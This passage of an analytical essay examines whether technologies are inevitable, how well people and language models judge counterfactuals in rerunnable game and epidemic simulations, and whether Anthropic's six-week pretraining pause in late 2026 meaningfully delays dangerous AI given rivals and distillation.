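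Fogel also suggested that engineers might have developed motor vehicles sooner if there had been no trains. In that case, people would have met the same need with a different machine.

### Technologies that were held back

If useful technologies were strictly inevitable, nobody could ever hold one back. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects apparent exceptions, in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harm to others. An exception is strong evidence against inevitability only if the technology was feasible and people able to develop it really wanted it.

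Supersonic airliners were feasible. Congress stopped paying for an American one in 1971, and in 1973 regulators banned civil supersonic flight over American land, partly because of the noise. Concorde, built by Britain and France, flew passengers from 1976 to 2003, but it used several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary jet, and only 14 entered airline service. The ban removed some of the best routes, so it probably reduced demand somewhat, but most airlines would have preferred cheaper aircraft anyway. President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban in June 2025. If supersonic airliners return, the ban will have delayed them by decades but not prevented them.

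Human reproductive cloning is a better example of a lasting taboo, since there is still no confirmed case thirty years after Dolly the sheep was born. It may well be feasible, because in 2018 Chinese scientists announced the birth of two cloned monkeys after implanting 79 embryos. A similar failure rate in women would be horrifying, and few people want a cloned child anyway. Barnett and colleagues call cloning a genuine counterexample, but they point out that it would take decades, if not centuries, to give anybody a competitive advantage. That is a fair reply, because governments gave up very little when they banned it.

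Parents and clinics have more reason to want heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's genes in a way its descendants inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited embryos that became twin girls, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. The world's reaction stopped others from following him openly. But most couples at risk of passing on a disease can already avoid it by screening embryos, and editing is still dangerous. The restraint may not last, since by late 2025 the American company Preventive had raised about $30 million to research the technique. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists the genetic engineering of humans as a plausible case of resistance that its researchers have not yet investigated.

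AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on Jeffrey Heninger's studies of nuclear power, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering that cools the planet by reflecting sunlight. Safety rules increased the cost of building American nuclear plants about tenfold, and having fewer plants gave engineers fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Deliberately infecting volunteers might have made COVID-19 vaccines available more than a month sooner, but it is unclear how much a drug company would have earned from the extra time. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which a power company cannot sell. AI Impacts thinks the biggest reason to doubt its own examples is this uncertainty about who stood to gain.

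Geoengineering is the example least open to that doubt. AI Impacts puts the cost at 1 to 10 billion dollars a year and the benefit at 1 to 10 trillion. Even with the highest cost and the lowest benefit, a country that paid for the whole scheme would break even if it received only 1 per cent of the benefit. Yet no country has tried, and opposition from scientists and activists has stopped even small experiments. Feasibility is less certain, since nobody can show that geoengineering is safe without running those experiments. The worst damage from warming is also still to come, so governments have not yet had the strongest incentive to try it. The taboo on research was also fragile. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

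These cases show that people don't always build what would be valuable, but they are much weaker evidence about technologies that would quickly make their owners richer or more powerful than their rivals.

### When competition leaves little choice

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by a logic of its own and that societies have to adapt to it. Historians who study single inventions usually reject it, because they find people arguing over designs, companies backing the wrong one, and governments changing their minds. Allan Dafoe defended a limited version in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He accepts that people have a good deal of freedom in particular decisions, but argues that over long periods and across many societies, military and economic competition rewards those that adopt powerful technologies. The others copy them, lose influence or disappear,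 much as weak states did in Tilly's account of Europe.

Under this mechanism, adoption is hard to avoid when a technology quickly gives its users a large advantage over those without it, when nobody can enforce an agreement not to adopt it, and when losing to a rival would be disastrous. Japan let its gunmaking decline during more than two centuries of peace and near-isolation under the Tokugawa shoguns, then rearmed as fast as it could after American warships arrived in 1853. Guns had been just as effective before 1853, but Japan had had no foreign enemy to use them against.

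Geoengineering does not meet these conditions, because a country that cools the planet also cools it for its rivals. Neither does cloning, because the advantage would come too late. Nuclear weapons come much closer, and Barnett and colleagues call them the true test of whether humanity can control technology. Yet many countries that could have built them relied on an ally's weapons instead. Competition made it very likely that somebody would build the bomb, but most governments still had a real choice about whether to build their own.

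The theory risks circular reasoning. If every technology that people resist is judged not to have offered a large enough advantage, the theory can never be shown to be wrong. To test it, someone would have to estimate a technology's advantage before knowing whether people resisted it.

### The claim that AI is already written

Barnett and colleagues first state their claim without exceptions. After discussing cloning and nuclear power, they limit it to technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". The narrower claim resembles Dafoe's account and is much easier to defend, but it doesn't imply that the future of AI is fixed in advance. On this version, AI's future depends on whether AI offers such an advantage and whether governments can enforce an agreement, and both are questions about the present.

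The argument that people will build AI that can do most human work is fairly strong. Thousands of capable people are looking for a way to build it, so success depends very little on luck or on any one of them. Companies expect to earn a great deal from it, and governments fear falling behind. AI Impacts also finds reasons to doubt that a taboo would work as well for AI as it did for geoengineering, since many people have already built careers in AI, and inspectors may find it hard to tell a data centre that is training a model from one that is updating a search engine. If AI of this kind is feasible and people keep trying, someone will probably build it. Nothing in the historical record makes this certain, however, and automating every job would also depend on what laws permit and what customers want.

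*Jan Kulveit's Shortform* objects that the argument assumes humanity will always be as bad at acting together as it has been. The objection is reasonable over the long periods for which determinism is supposed to hold, because institutions can change a great deal in a century. But the fact that coordination could improve is not evidence that it will improve in time.

Two of the essay's other historical examples, Britain's ban on exporting machinery and the American controls on encryption, were attempts to keep an existing technology from spreading, so they cannot show whether governments could have prevented its invention. The essay also says that Catholic monarchies censored printers but failed to stop the growth of Protestantism. Protestantism did spread widely, but Spain and Italy stayed overwhelmingly Catholic, partly because of censorship.

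Barnett and colleagues accept that barriers can delay a technology, which is most of what a supporter of restraint needs to show about timing. They argue separately that delay would be bad because automation would bring medical cures and great wealth, but simultaneous invention is irrelevant to that argument. They also suggest that inventions come quickly once the conditions are in place. Their example is OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which was trained in 2022, about two years after enough computing power for it became available. But that computing power existed because companies had chosen to pay for the chips. A government that restricted such spending would change one of the conditions, just as a world without telegraph companies would have changed the conditions for both Bell and Gray.

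Comparing isolated civilisations shows how much timing can matter. The Aztecs and the Spanish had independently developed cities, irrigation, taxes and professional armies, which is good evidence that societies tend to solve similar problems in similar ways. But when they met in 1519, only the Spanish had steel, guns and ocean-going ships. Perhaps the Aztecs would have developed all three in another few thousand years, but the Spanish conquered them first.

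The same meeting shows why it matters who gets a technology first, even if many people could have invented it. When several people invent the same thing independently, that is good evidence that each inventor was replaceable, but much weaker evidence that a replacement would have used the invention in the same way. If a less careful company or a hostile government would otherwise lead in AI, that is an argument for building it first, but the same reasoning favours standing aside if the likely replacement is more careful. We cannot tell from the history of invention how careful the replacement would be.

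The form AI takes is probably the most open to choice. Most nuclear power stations use reactors cooled by ordinary water, largely because the United States Navy chose that type for its submarines in the 1950s. Other designs worked, but they never caught up in experience or investment. Li and colleagues likewise say that science could have advanced with Alonzo Church's mathematical account of computation instead of Alan Turing's. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies to Mechanize that people can still speed up some technologies relative to others.

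Barnett and colleagues argue that AI that assists workers will eventually lose to AI that replaces them, because a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. This is persuasive for cleaning, where customers mostly care about the price and can see whether the room is clean, but less so where the law requires a person to take responsibility, as with a judge's verdict or a surgeon's decision to operate. Competition might eventually erode those laws too, but much more slowly if a country's courts don't have to compete with other countries' courts.

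## How accurate counterfactual judgments are in worlds that can be rerun

Fogel, York and Scheidel all argued carefully about worlds that never existed, so nobody can check whether they were right. In a computer game, researchers can save the game, change something, play on from the same point, and score counterfactual judgments against what happens. They have published only a little evidence of this kind so far, and most of it concerns language models rather than people.

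### FOCUS

Intelligence analysts who review a failure often conclude that they would have avoided it if they had worked differently, and that conclusion can become a rule for next time. IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, set up a programme to test such conclusions. According to its *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, hardly anyone had measured how often such conclusions are right.

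Tetlock, whose team took part, described the method in a 2019 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*. Computer-controlled civilisations played Civilization V, a game in which players found cities, develop technology and fight wars. Participants then read a report of the whole game. The organisers asked what would have happened if something had gone differently at, say, turn 100, and compared the answers with reruns of the game. Participants could not rerun the game themselves, read its code or use machine learning. This left them about as ignorant as an analyst looking back at policy towards Iraq. According to Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions*, FOCUS also used a pandemic simulator.

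Some people who knew the game very well forecast badly, and some who knew little about it did reasonably well with simple statistical rules. Tetlock had more or less assumed that good players would be good forecasters. His interviewer suggested that players develop a feel for the best moves but not for moves they would never consider, and a counterfactual question may be about one of those. General Groves likewise forecast the Soviet bomb badly despite his inside knowledge.

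Widmer, Summerville and colleagues describe one FOCUS team's procedure in *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*. Participants spent an hour learning one of five simulations and three hours learning a method called IMPACT. They then worked in groups of three for 12 hours over six days, answering six questions about each of three counterfactual scenarios. Each participant first studied the background and looked for comparable cases, then built a causal model with at least five factors, and then gave a most likely outcome and a probability for each range of outcomes. After the group discussed its disagreements, everyone revised their forecasts.

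Widmer and colleagues compared ten ways of combining the three members' answers with a plain average. The best method also counted the forecasts members had made before the discussion, and it reduced the error score by 0.0066. Giving more weight to the members whom their teammates trusted most increased the error score by 0.0034. The paper does not give the plain average's score, so it is hard to tell how much these differences matter. With ten methods and such small differences, the best result may also be partly due to luck.

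Few other accuracy results from FOCUS seem to be public. IARPA says that hundreds of people took part and that the programme helped analysts answer counterfactual questions correctly, but it gives no scores. FOCUS showed that researchers can test counterfactual judgment, but its public results provide very little evidence of how accurate that judgment is.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way.

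False certainty worsens the score. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events an 80 per cent chance each, and eight of them happen. The average score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10, or 0.16. If the forecaster had called all ten certain, the average would have been 0.20, because each of the two misses would have scored 1.

### Altering a saved game

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026) describes a test of this kind for language models. The test uses Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series.

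Five computer-controlled civilisations play until turn 60. A program then writes a report giving each civilisation's size, wealth, technology and government, its history at five-turn intervals, and a log of events. The forecaster sees this report but nothing that happens later. In one game, a civilisation called Komi had 19 cities at turn 60, while two others had lost all their territory. An ordinary question might be whether Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240.

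For a counterfactual question, the researchers copied the saved game from turn 60, changed one thing in the copy and let the altered game continue. They either switched a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury, which was more than the 455 held by the richest civilisation in Komi's game.

The researchers asked each model for a forecast without the change and a forecast with it, then scored both against the altered game. A model gained from taking the change into account if its second forecast was closer. All nine models in the main comparison gained on average, by 0.029 to 0.057 on the Brier scale for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. These gains are modest, since raising a forecast from 50 to 55 per cent for an event that then happens gains about 0.05.

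The researchers ran a placebo check on another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to test whether the word "if" alone could have changed the models' answers. When the question contained an "if" clause that changed nothing, the model scored 0.165, almost the same as its usual 0.169. With the real switch to a republic it scored 0.360, so it was responding to the content of the change. But 0.360 is much worse than the score for answering 50 per cent every time, so the result is no evidence that the model understood what a republic would do. A model can also improve its forecast of the altered game by considering the change and still forecast badly, if its original forecast would have been even worse.

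Forecasts for later turns were also less accurate. The nine models' average Brier score on ordinary questions, where lower is better, was 0.205 at turn 90, 0.287 at turn 210 and 0.264 at turn 270. The last two are worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50 per cent would score. The models scored below 0.032 on questions about turn 60 itself, so the later errors were not simply due to misreading the reports. This evidence seems to support Levy's advice to prefer counterfactuals with a short chain of events.

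Lee and colleagues also tried the test on ten people, who answered 24 questions about the future of two games by dividing their probability among five ranges. On a different error measure, where lower is again better, the participants averaged 0.171 and their combined forecast scored 0.154. Dividing the probability equally among the ranges scored 0.152, slightly better than either. The researchers treat the pilot as a check that people can do the task at all. That is sensible, because the participants were members of the general public and the game was unfamiliar, so the results cannot show how well historians would do.

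### What accompanies a change and what follows from it

A civilisation in Freeciv has to discover the republic before it can become one, so republics tend to be more advanced than other civilisations already. If they also grow faster, their new government may not be the reason. P(Y|X) is the probability that Y happens in cases where X happens, while P(Y|do(X)) is the probability that Y happens if somebody brings X about. The researchers can edit a saved game to turn a less advanced civilisation into a republic immediately, which separates the effect of the government from the effect of whatever usually leads to it.

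Forecasters often supply the first probability, but policymakers need the second. As an example with invented figures, suppose a government may pass a law that licenses the most capable AI systems, and the next year could go in 100 equally likely ways. Alarming evidence about AI appears in 40 of them and not in the other 60.

| | Cases | Law passes in | Chance of a serious accident with the law | Chance without it |
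| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarming evidence | 40 | 30 | 30% | 40% |
| No alarming evidence | 60 | 6 | 5% | 10% |

The law lowers the chance of an accident in both situations, but accidents are much more common where it passes, because the government mostly passes it when the danger is already high. The 36 cases with the law have 9.3 expected accidents (30 × 0.30 + 6 × 0.05), or 26 per cent. The 64 cases without it have 9.4 (10 × 0.40 + 54 × 0.10), or 15 per cent.

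If the government passed the law in all 100 cases, there would be 40 × 0.30 + 60 × 0.05 = 15 accidents. If it never passed the law, there would be 40 × 0.40 + 60 × 0.10 = 22. So the law cuts the risk by 7 percentage points, although a simple comparison of the conditional forecasts suggests that it adds 11.

A conditional prediction market has the same problem. Traders bet on whether there will be an accident if the law passes, and the market refunds them if it doesn't. Since these bets count only when the government acts, well-informed traders would price an accident at 26 per cent with the law and 15 per cent without it. Both prices would be correct, but a minister would be wrong to read the difference as the effect of the law. People could misread a market on AI accidents with and without a pause in the same way.

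Better forecasters would not solve this, because the Brier score also rewards forecasts of 26 and 15 per cent. Asking separate questions for years with and without alarming evidence would solve it only if the question writers know what drives the government's decision. Passing the law by lottery would also work, because a law passed at random cannot be a sign of danger.

In historical arguments, someone who asks what would have happened without X usually knows what happened with it, and should use that knowledge. If Komi in fact had 40 cities by turn 240, it was probably stronger at turn 60 than it appeared from the report, so it might well have passed 25 even with less gold. FOCUS participants could reason this way because they saw the whole game. Forecasters in ForecastBench-Sim see nothing after turn 60, so their position is more like that of a politician choosing a policy than a historian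 explaining one.

### A thousand reruns

The June test compared each forecast with a single continuation of the game, so luck affected the scores. In November, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on a larger version of the test, which replays the same saved game 1,000 times with different random events. If something happens in 300 of the replays, its probability is 30 per cent, and a forecast of 50 per cent is wrong by 20 points however any one game turns out.

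In Freeciv, models first forecast an outcome, then learned of something that happened between turns 61 and 90, such as a civilisation losing three cities, and forecast again. The correct second forecast was P(Y|X), the share of replays with the event in which the outcome also occurred. When the news changed the correct probability by more than 5 percentage points, models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94 per cent of the time. But the size of the change was often wrong, and on average the second forecasts were no better than the first.

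Given the news, the models had an average squared error of 0.119, equivalent to missing by about 34 percentage points each time. A forecaster who ignored the news would have missed by about 25 points using the average from the other games, and by only 12 using the true probability from before the news. Most of the models' error therefore came from misjudging that earlier probability.

If people reason similarly, claims that an event made an outcome more or less likely deserve more trust than claims about how much. A claim that an event was necessary is a claim about how much, because it implies that the outcome's probability would have been zero without the event. The poor starting estimates are also a reason to count comparable cases before studying one closely. But Lee and colleagues point out that some error was unavoidable, because the replays started from the full saved game while the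 models saw only a report. They also ran each model at its lowest reasoning setting.

The models did better at forecasting a simulated epidemic. The researchers simulated a region of 5,000 people and told the models that on day 21 a quarter, half or 90 per cent of residents would receive a vaccine that cut the risk of infection at each exposure by 95 per cent. The models then forecast the number of new infections by day 40 or day 60. Their error averaged about 0.7 on a scale where zero is the best score, compared with 2.86 for a simple forecast that ignored the vaccine. All 23 models that answered every question beat that forecast.

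This was a causal question, P(Y|do(X)), and in that respect harder than the Freeciv question, but infections spread by well-understood rules. For the case without vaccination, a textbook calculation from the figures in the report beat 17 of the 24 models. Tetlock and Belkin's demand that a counterfactual fit well-established theory looks reasonable in such a field, but Freeciv and arms control have no comparable textbook theory.

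### Disputed turning points between the United States and China

Researchers cannot rerun real history to score counterfactual claims, but they can ask what those claims imply about people's other beliefs. Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021), in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, tried this in a pilot project. American experts blamed the decline in relations on various decisions, so the researchers asked how much a different decision would change the experts' current beliefs about China.

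They interviewed 15 experts and read the work of many more. They sorted the opinions into four schools by how aggressive each thought China's intentions were and how strong it thought China's capabilities were. Then they estimated the probabilities each school would give to five possible futures, including a Chinese military attack within ten years and Chinese military strength equal to America's.

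The researchers then considered four alternative histories, in which the United States had pressed Taiwan more consistently to prepare its defences, had never invaded Afghanistan and Iraq, had taken a harder line in a dispute over the South China Sea, or had stayed in the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. For each one, they revised their estimate of how every school would see China's intentions and capabilities, and calculated what this implied for the five futures.

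The forecasts changed very little. The school most worried about China put the probability of a military attack within ten years at 39 per cent, and at 32 per cent with a better-defended Taiwan, although this school included the strongest supporters of Taiwanese defence spending. Removing the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq lowered the estimated chance of an attempt to seize Taiwan by only 3 points. Scoblic and colleagues suggest that some famous turning points may not have changed much, so politicians may be fighting over decisions that mattered little.

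The researchers acknowledge that none of these numbers measures what would really have happened. They worked out the probabilities themselves from what the experts had said and written, so an expert who saw the 32 per cent might reject it.

The design may also explain part of the result, because the model lets a change to the past affect the future only through beliefs about China's intentions and capabilities. The main argument for stronger Taiwanese defences is that they would make an invasion harder even if China's aims and forces stayed the same. The model has no obvious way to represent that effect, so 7 points may be too low. Even 7 points is not obviously small, since a policy that really reduced the chance of war from 39 to 32 per cent would prevent about one war in every 14 such situations. That would justify considerable debate in Washington.

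The method is still useful for finding inconsistencies. If someone says that one decision ruined relations with China, but their forecasts would hardly change if the decision had gone the other way, they have to give up one of those beliefs or explain how both can be true.

### From games to history

IARPA funded FOCUS, which used the game Civilization V, because it hoped that people who learned to reason well about a game would also reason better about real events. In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock calls this a "leap of faith". He thinks the game resembles history because in both, many causes interact, some events cannot be reversed, and chance plays a part.

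These games differ greatly from real history, though. Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, whereas governments learn and change their aims. FOCUS participants could read everything that happened in a game, but historians of the Soviet bomb waited decades for the archives. People also have no political stake in whether a simulated Sweden attacks the Incas. The biases Tetlock found among Cold War experts came largely from attachment to their own theories, and a game gives people little practice in resisting that attachment.

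Training in one subject seems to help with another, but in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, Tetlock describes the effects as modest and advises people to practise on questions close to the ones they care about. That is hard to do for historical counterfactuals, because people never find out the answers and so can't learn from them. Predicting the results of randomised trials before they are published would be a reasonable substitute, since trials show the effects of an intervention, although nobody runs trials of treaties or arms races.

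The most direct evidence that results from a game apply to the real world is that models made the same mistake in both. In Freeciv, Lee and colleagues asked models for a number that the true value should exceed no more than 25 per cent of the time. For forecasts 150 turns ahead, the true value exceeded it 56 per cent of the time. They then tested 28 models on American measles records from 1928 to 1962, and the outcome exceeded the equivalent number 82 per cent of the time for forecasts 20 weeks ahead. In both settings the models gave too little probability to large increases. These were forecasts of actual events rather than alternative histories, and although they show that the models have the same weakness in both settings, they don't show that training in a game would correct it.

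A bad score in a game is probably better evidence about history than a good one. The game has fixed rules, a full record and no ideology, so forecasters who cannot predict it 150 turns ahead have little reason to feel confident about a century of European politics. Historians do, however, know far more about how people behave than a newcomer knows about Freeciv. That knowledge helps most in judging what a particular government would have done in the next few months, such as whether Truman would have stayed restrained after the Korean War began. It helps much less in judging whether an undivided Europe would eventually have had an industrial revolution.

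## Whether one AI developer's pause changes anything

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, by at least six weeks. Nobody can rerun history without the delay to measure its effect, but forecasters have simulated it. On 1 December, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published an estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

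Opponents of pauses often say that one developer's pause achieves nothing because the others will carry on. Whether they are right depends on how much the pause slows that developer, how close its rivals are, and how much those rivals rely on its work.

### What Anthropic delayed

A forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the key paragraph of the announcement. Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the next model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. It also wanted to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, from theft. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

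Only Anthropic knows when the training would otherwise have begun. One reader of the post suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining other models and needed its computers for post-training, the later stages that improve an existing model. If so, the next run would have started in January anyway and the pause delayed nothing. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That is some reassurance, but an honest manager could still believe the run would have started earlier than it really would have.

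### How six weeks became three days

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the estimate of two to three days as a median and thinks it is slightly too low. The estimate is so small because Anthropic delayed pretraining but did not stop research.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts come from a model in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) builds a variant of this model and describes two of the original's inputs. In the original model, computing power grows by about 180 per cent a year however fast AI progresses, and AI systems quickly acquire "research taste", or good judgement about experiments.

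A simpler calculation shows how a six-week delay can set research back by less than six weeks. Suppose the delayed model would have made research g times as fast as Anthropic's existing models do. The company works at the old speed for 42 days, so it loses 42 × (1 − 1/g) days. The loss is about 2.4 days if the new model would have made research 6 per cent faster, 8.4 days if 25 per cent faster, and 21 days if twice as fast. The fixed growth of computing power reduces these losses somewhat, because Anthropic can make up the missing work later on larger machines.

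The result therefore depends heavily on how far post-training can replace a new round of pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that matches the best human AI researchers. If they are wrong and progress has to wait for a new pretrained model, the delay could be much closer to six weeks. It would probably still be shorter than that, because a run that starts in January can use ideas researchers discovered after November. Larsen and colleagues call such unused progress an overhang, and warn that it lets developers catch up quickly once a limit ends.

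Other assumptions affect the forecast date much more than they affect the delay. ronbodkin assumed that AI systems learn only slowly to tell whether a good test result reflects a model that is actually better. This moved the date when AI outperforms top experts at nearly everything from June 2027 to February 2029. Twenty months is far longer than three days, but the same assumption applies to the simulated worlds with and without the pause, so much of the error cancels out when forecasters subtract one date from the other.

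The group and others have used similar models to estimate the effect of stronger measures. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) examines Amodei's proposal that companies wait before using each new model for their own AI research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) considers a limit on the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable.

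| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
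| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 15 per cent limit on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year | Rapid self-improvement of AI | Larsen and Dean |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. If the company keeps it up, by these estimates it will have a larger effect than the six-week pretraining delay, because it applies to every new model. Lifland's figures agree with Gould and Bostock's, but this is weak confirmation because both used the AI Futures Project's model.

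A single six-week delay during which research continues could plausibly have an effect of days, though a few weeks is also possible. Neither estimate includes the benefit of the better security that Anthropic said the delay was for. If that security prevents a rival from stealing the next model, the delay could slow that rival by months.

### How close the others are

Anthropic's nearest rivals are other American companies. In October the research group Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had tied for first place on its index of AI capabilities. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind, level with another Anthropic model, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic took the lead in November with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, a record according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

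*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap to open-weight models, which anyone can download, more carefully. It counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

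Other measures give somewhat different gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average of about four months from Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one set of tests for models of all ages, because every test belongs to a particular period. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at around 3 per cent, which is hard to compare with estimates in months because a small difference in scores may take weeks or many months to close.

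All these gaps are between models the public can use. Companies may have stronger models they have not released, as Raschka points out, so a competitor could be closer to Anthropic, or further behind, than the public scores suggest.

The other developers have not carried on entirely unchanged either. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. But OpenAI's own safety problems caused these delays, so they are not evidence that companies follow Anthropic's example.

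There is a little evidence that other developers might join a pause. In the critical essay *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Goertzel (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed Amodei's September call to slow down, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it more cautiously. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed common limits on how well new models may predict text, which Larsen and colleagues would welcome despite some weaknesses. But agreeing that everyone should slow down is much easier than slowing down alone, and a proposal for common limits commits nobody until others accept it.

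### Whether followers depend on the leader

A developer three months behind the leader might be doing its own research and reaching each stage three months later, or it might be copying the leader and taking about three months to do so. Both would produce the same steady gap, so measurements like Raschka's cannot show what the follower would do if the leader stopped.

One way to copy a stronger model is to train on its outputs, which is called distillation. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Parrack warns that the American lead is an illusion if China can close most of the gap overnight by distilling American models, stealing their weights or copying secret methods.

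A reader of StanislavKrym's post thinks Chinese companies are starting to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation much harder. If so, distillation was helping the Chinese companies a good deal, but the reader gives no figures.

Computing power offers a rough check. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If so, a Chinese company working alone should fall steadily further behind. But in Raschka's figures, the Chinese gap at release shrank from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Something has helped these companies keep up. It could be distillation, but it could also be published research or more efficient methods, and three releases are too few to establish a trend.

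Access to chips affects how fast followers can progress, but it does not make them dependent on Anthropic. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. A delay in one company's training does not change that distribution. Chips are also not the only constraint, since Amazon has plenty of them but its open-weight model is further behind than Moonshot's.

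*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) argues that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. This is plausible if all the leading American companies slow down. If only Anthropic does, Chinese companies can distil OpenAI's or Google's models instead. They can also keep using the models Anthropic has already released, so the delay would not affect them until its next model was late.

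### What dependence does to a delay

Suppose a pause sets the leader back by D days, and its nearest rival is G days behind. Let s be the share of the leader's delay that passes on to the rival, which is 0 if the rival works independently and 1 if it can only copy the leader. The pause then delays the world's first dangerous system by D or G + s × D days, whichever is smaller, because either the leader or the rival may get there first.

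| Leader's real delay | Rival's distance behind | Delay if the rival is independent | Delay if half the leader's delay passes on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 days | 30 days | 2.5 days | 2.5 days |
| 42 days | 30 days | 30 days | 42 days |
| 180 days | 30 days | 30 days | 120 days |
| 180 days | 90 days | 90 days | 180 days |
| 360 days | 90 days | 90 days | 270 days |

If the AI Futures Project's estimate is right, Anthropic's delay is so short that the first dangerous system would arrive at about the same time whether or not the rival depends on Anthropic's progress. York's conclusion about the hydrogen bomb likewise holds under either assumption about the rival. If an AI developer paused for six months or a year, the choice of assumption would matter a great deal.

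If the leader's real delay is D days, a follower reaches the same level s × D days later than it otherwise would, where s is the follower's dependence on the leader, from 0 to 1. After a real delay of 42 days, an independent follower would still reach that level on time, and a half-dependent one would reach it 21 days late. This date matters most if the main danger is that anyone will be able to download a dangerous model.

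A share of one half is probably much too high for a pause by a single company. If a follower copied equally from three American companies and could not switch between them, only a third of that dependence would be on Anthropic, and s would be about 0.17. Since followers can switch, the real figure is likely lower still. The table's figures also depend on the pausing company being ahead. If another company would have reached the dangerous level first, the pause doesn't delay the first arrival.

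It is roughly right that a short pause by one developer hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. The same isn't true of a long pause by several developers at once, because followers would then have nobody ahead of them to copy.

### The case for careful developers at the front

A related claim is that careful developers should be among the leaders because somebody less careful would otherwise lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he founded Anthropic on the theory that it could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. This counterfactual claim is about the whole industry and is much larger than any claim about six weeks.

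Amodei calls the main mechanism a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can adopt, and its practices attract skilled people, whom competitors try to win back by behaving better. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. He also argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. But he admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field.

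Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety practices far from adequate, and notes that by Amodei's account the company could influence others from second place. Amodei answers that its influence is weaker from there.

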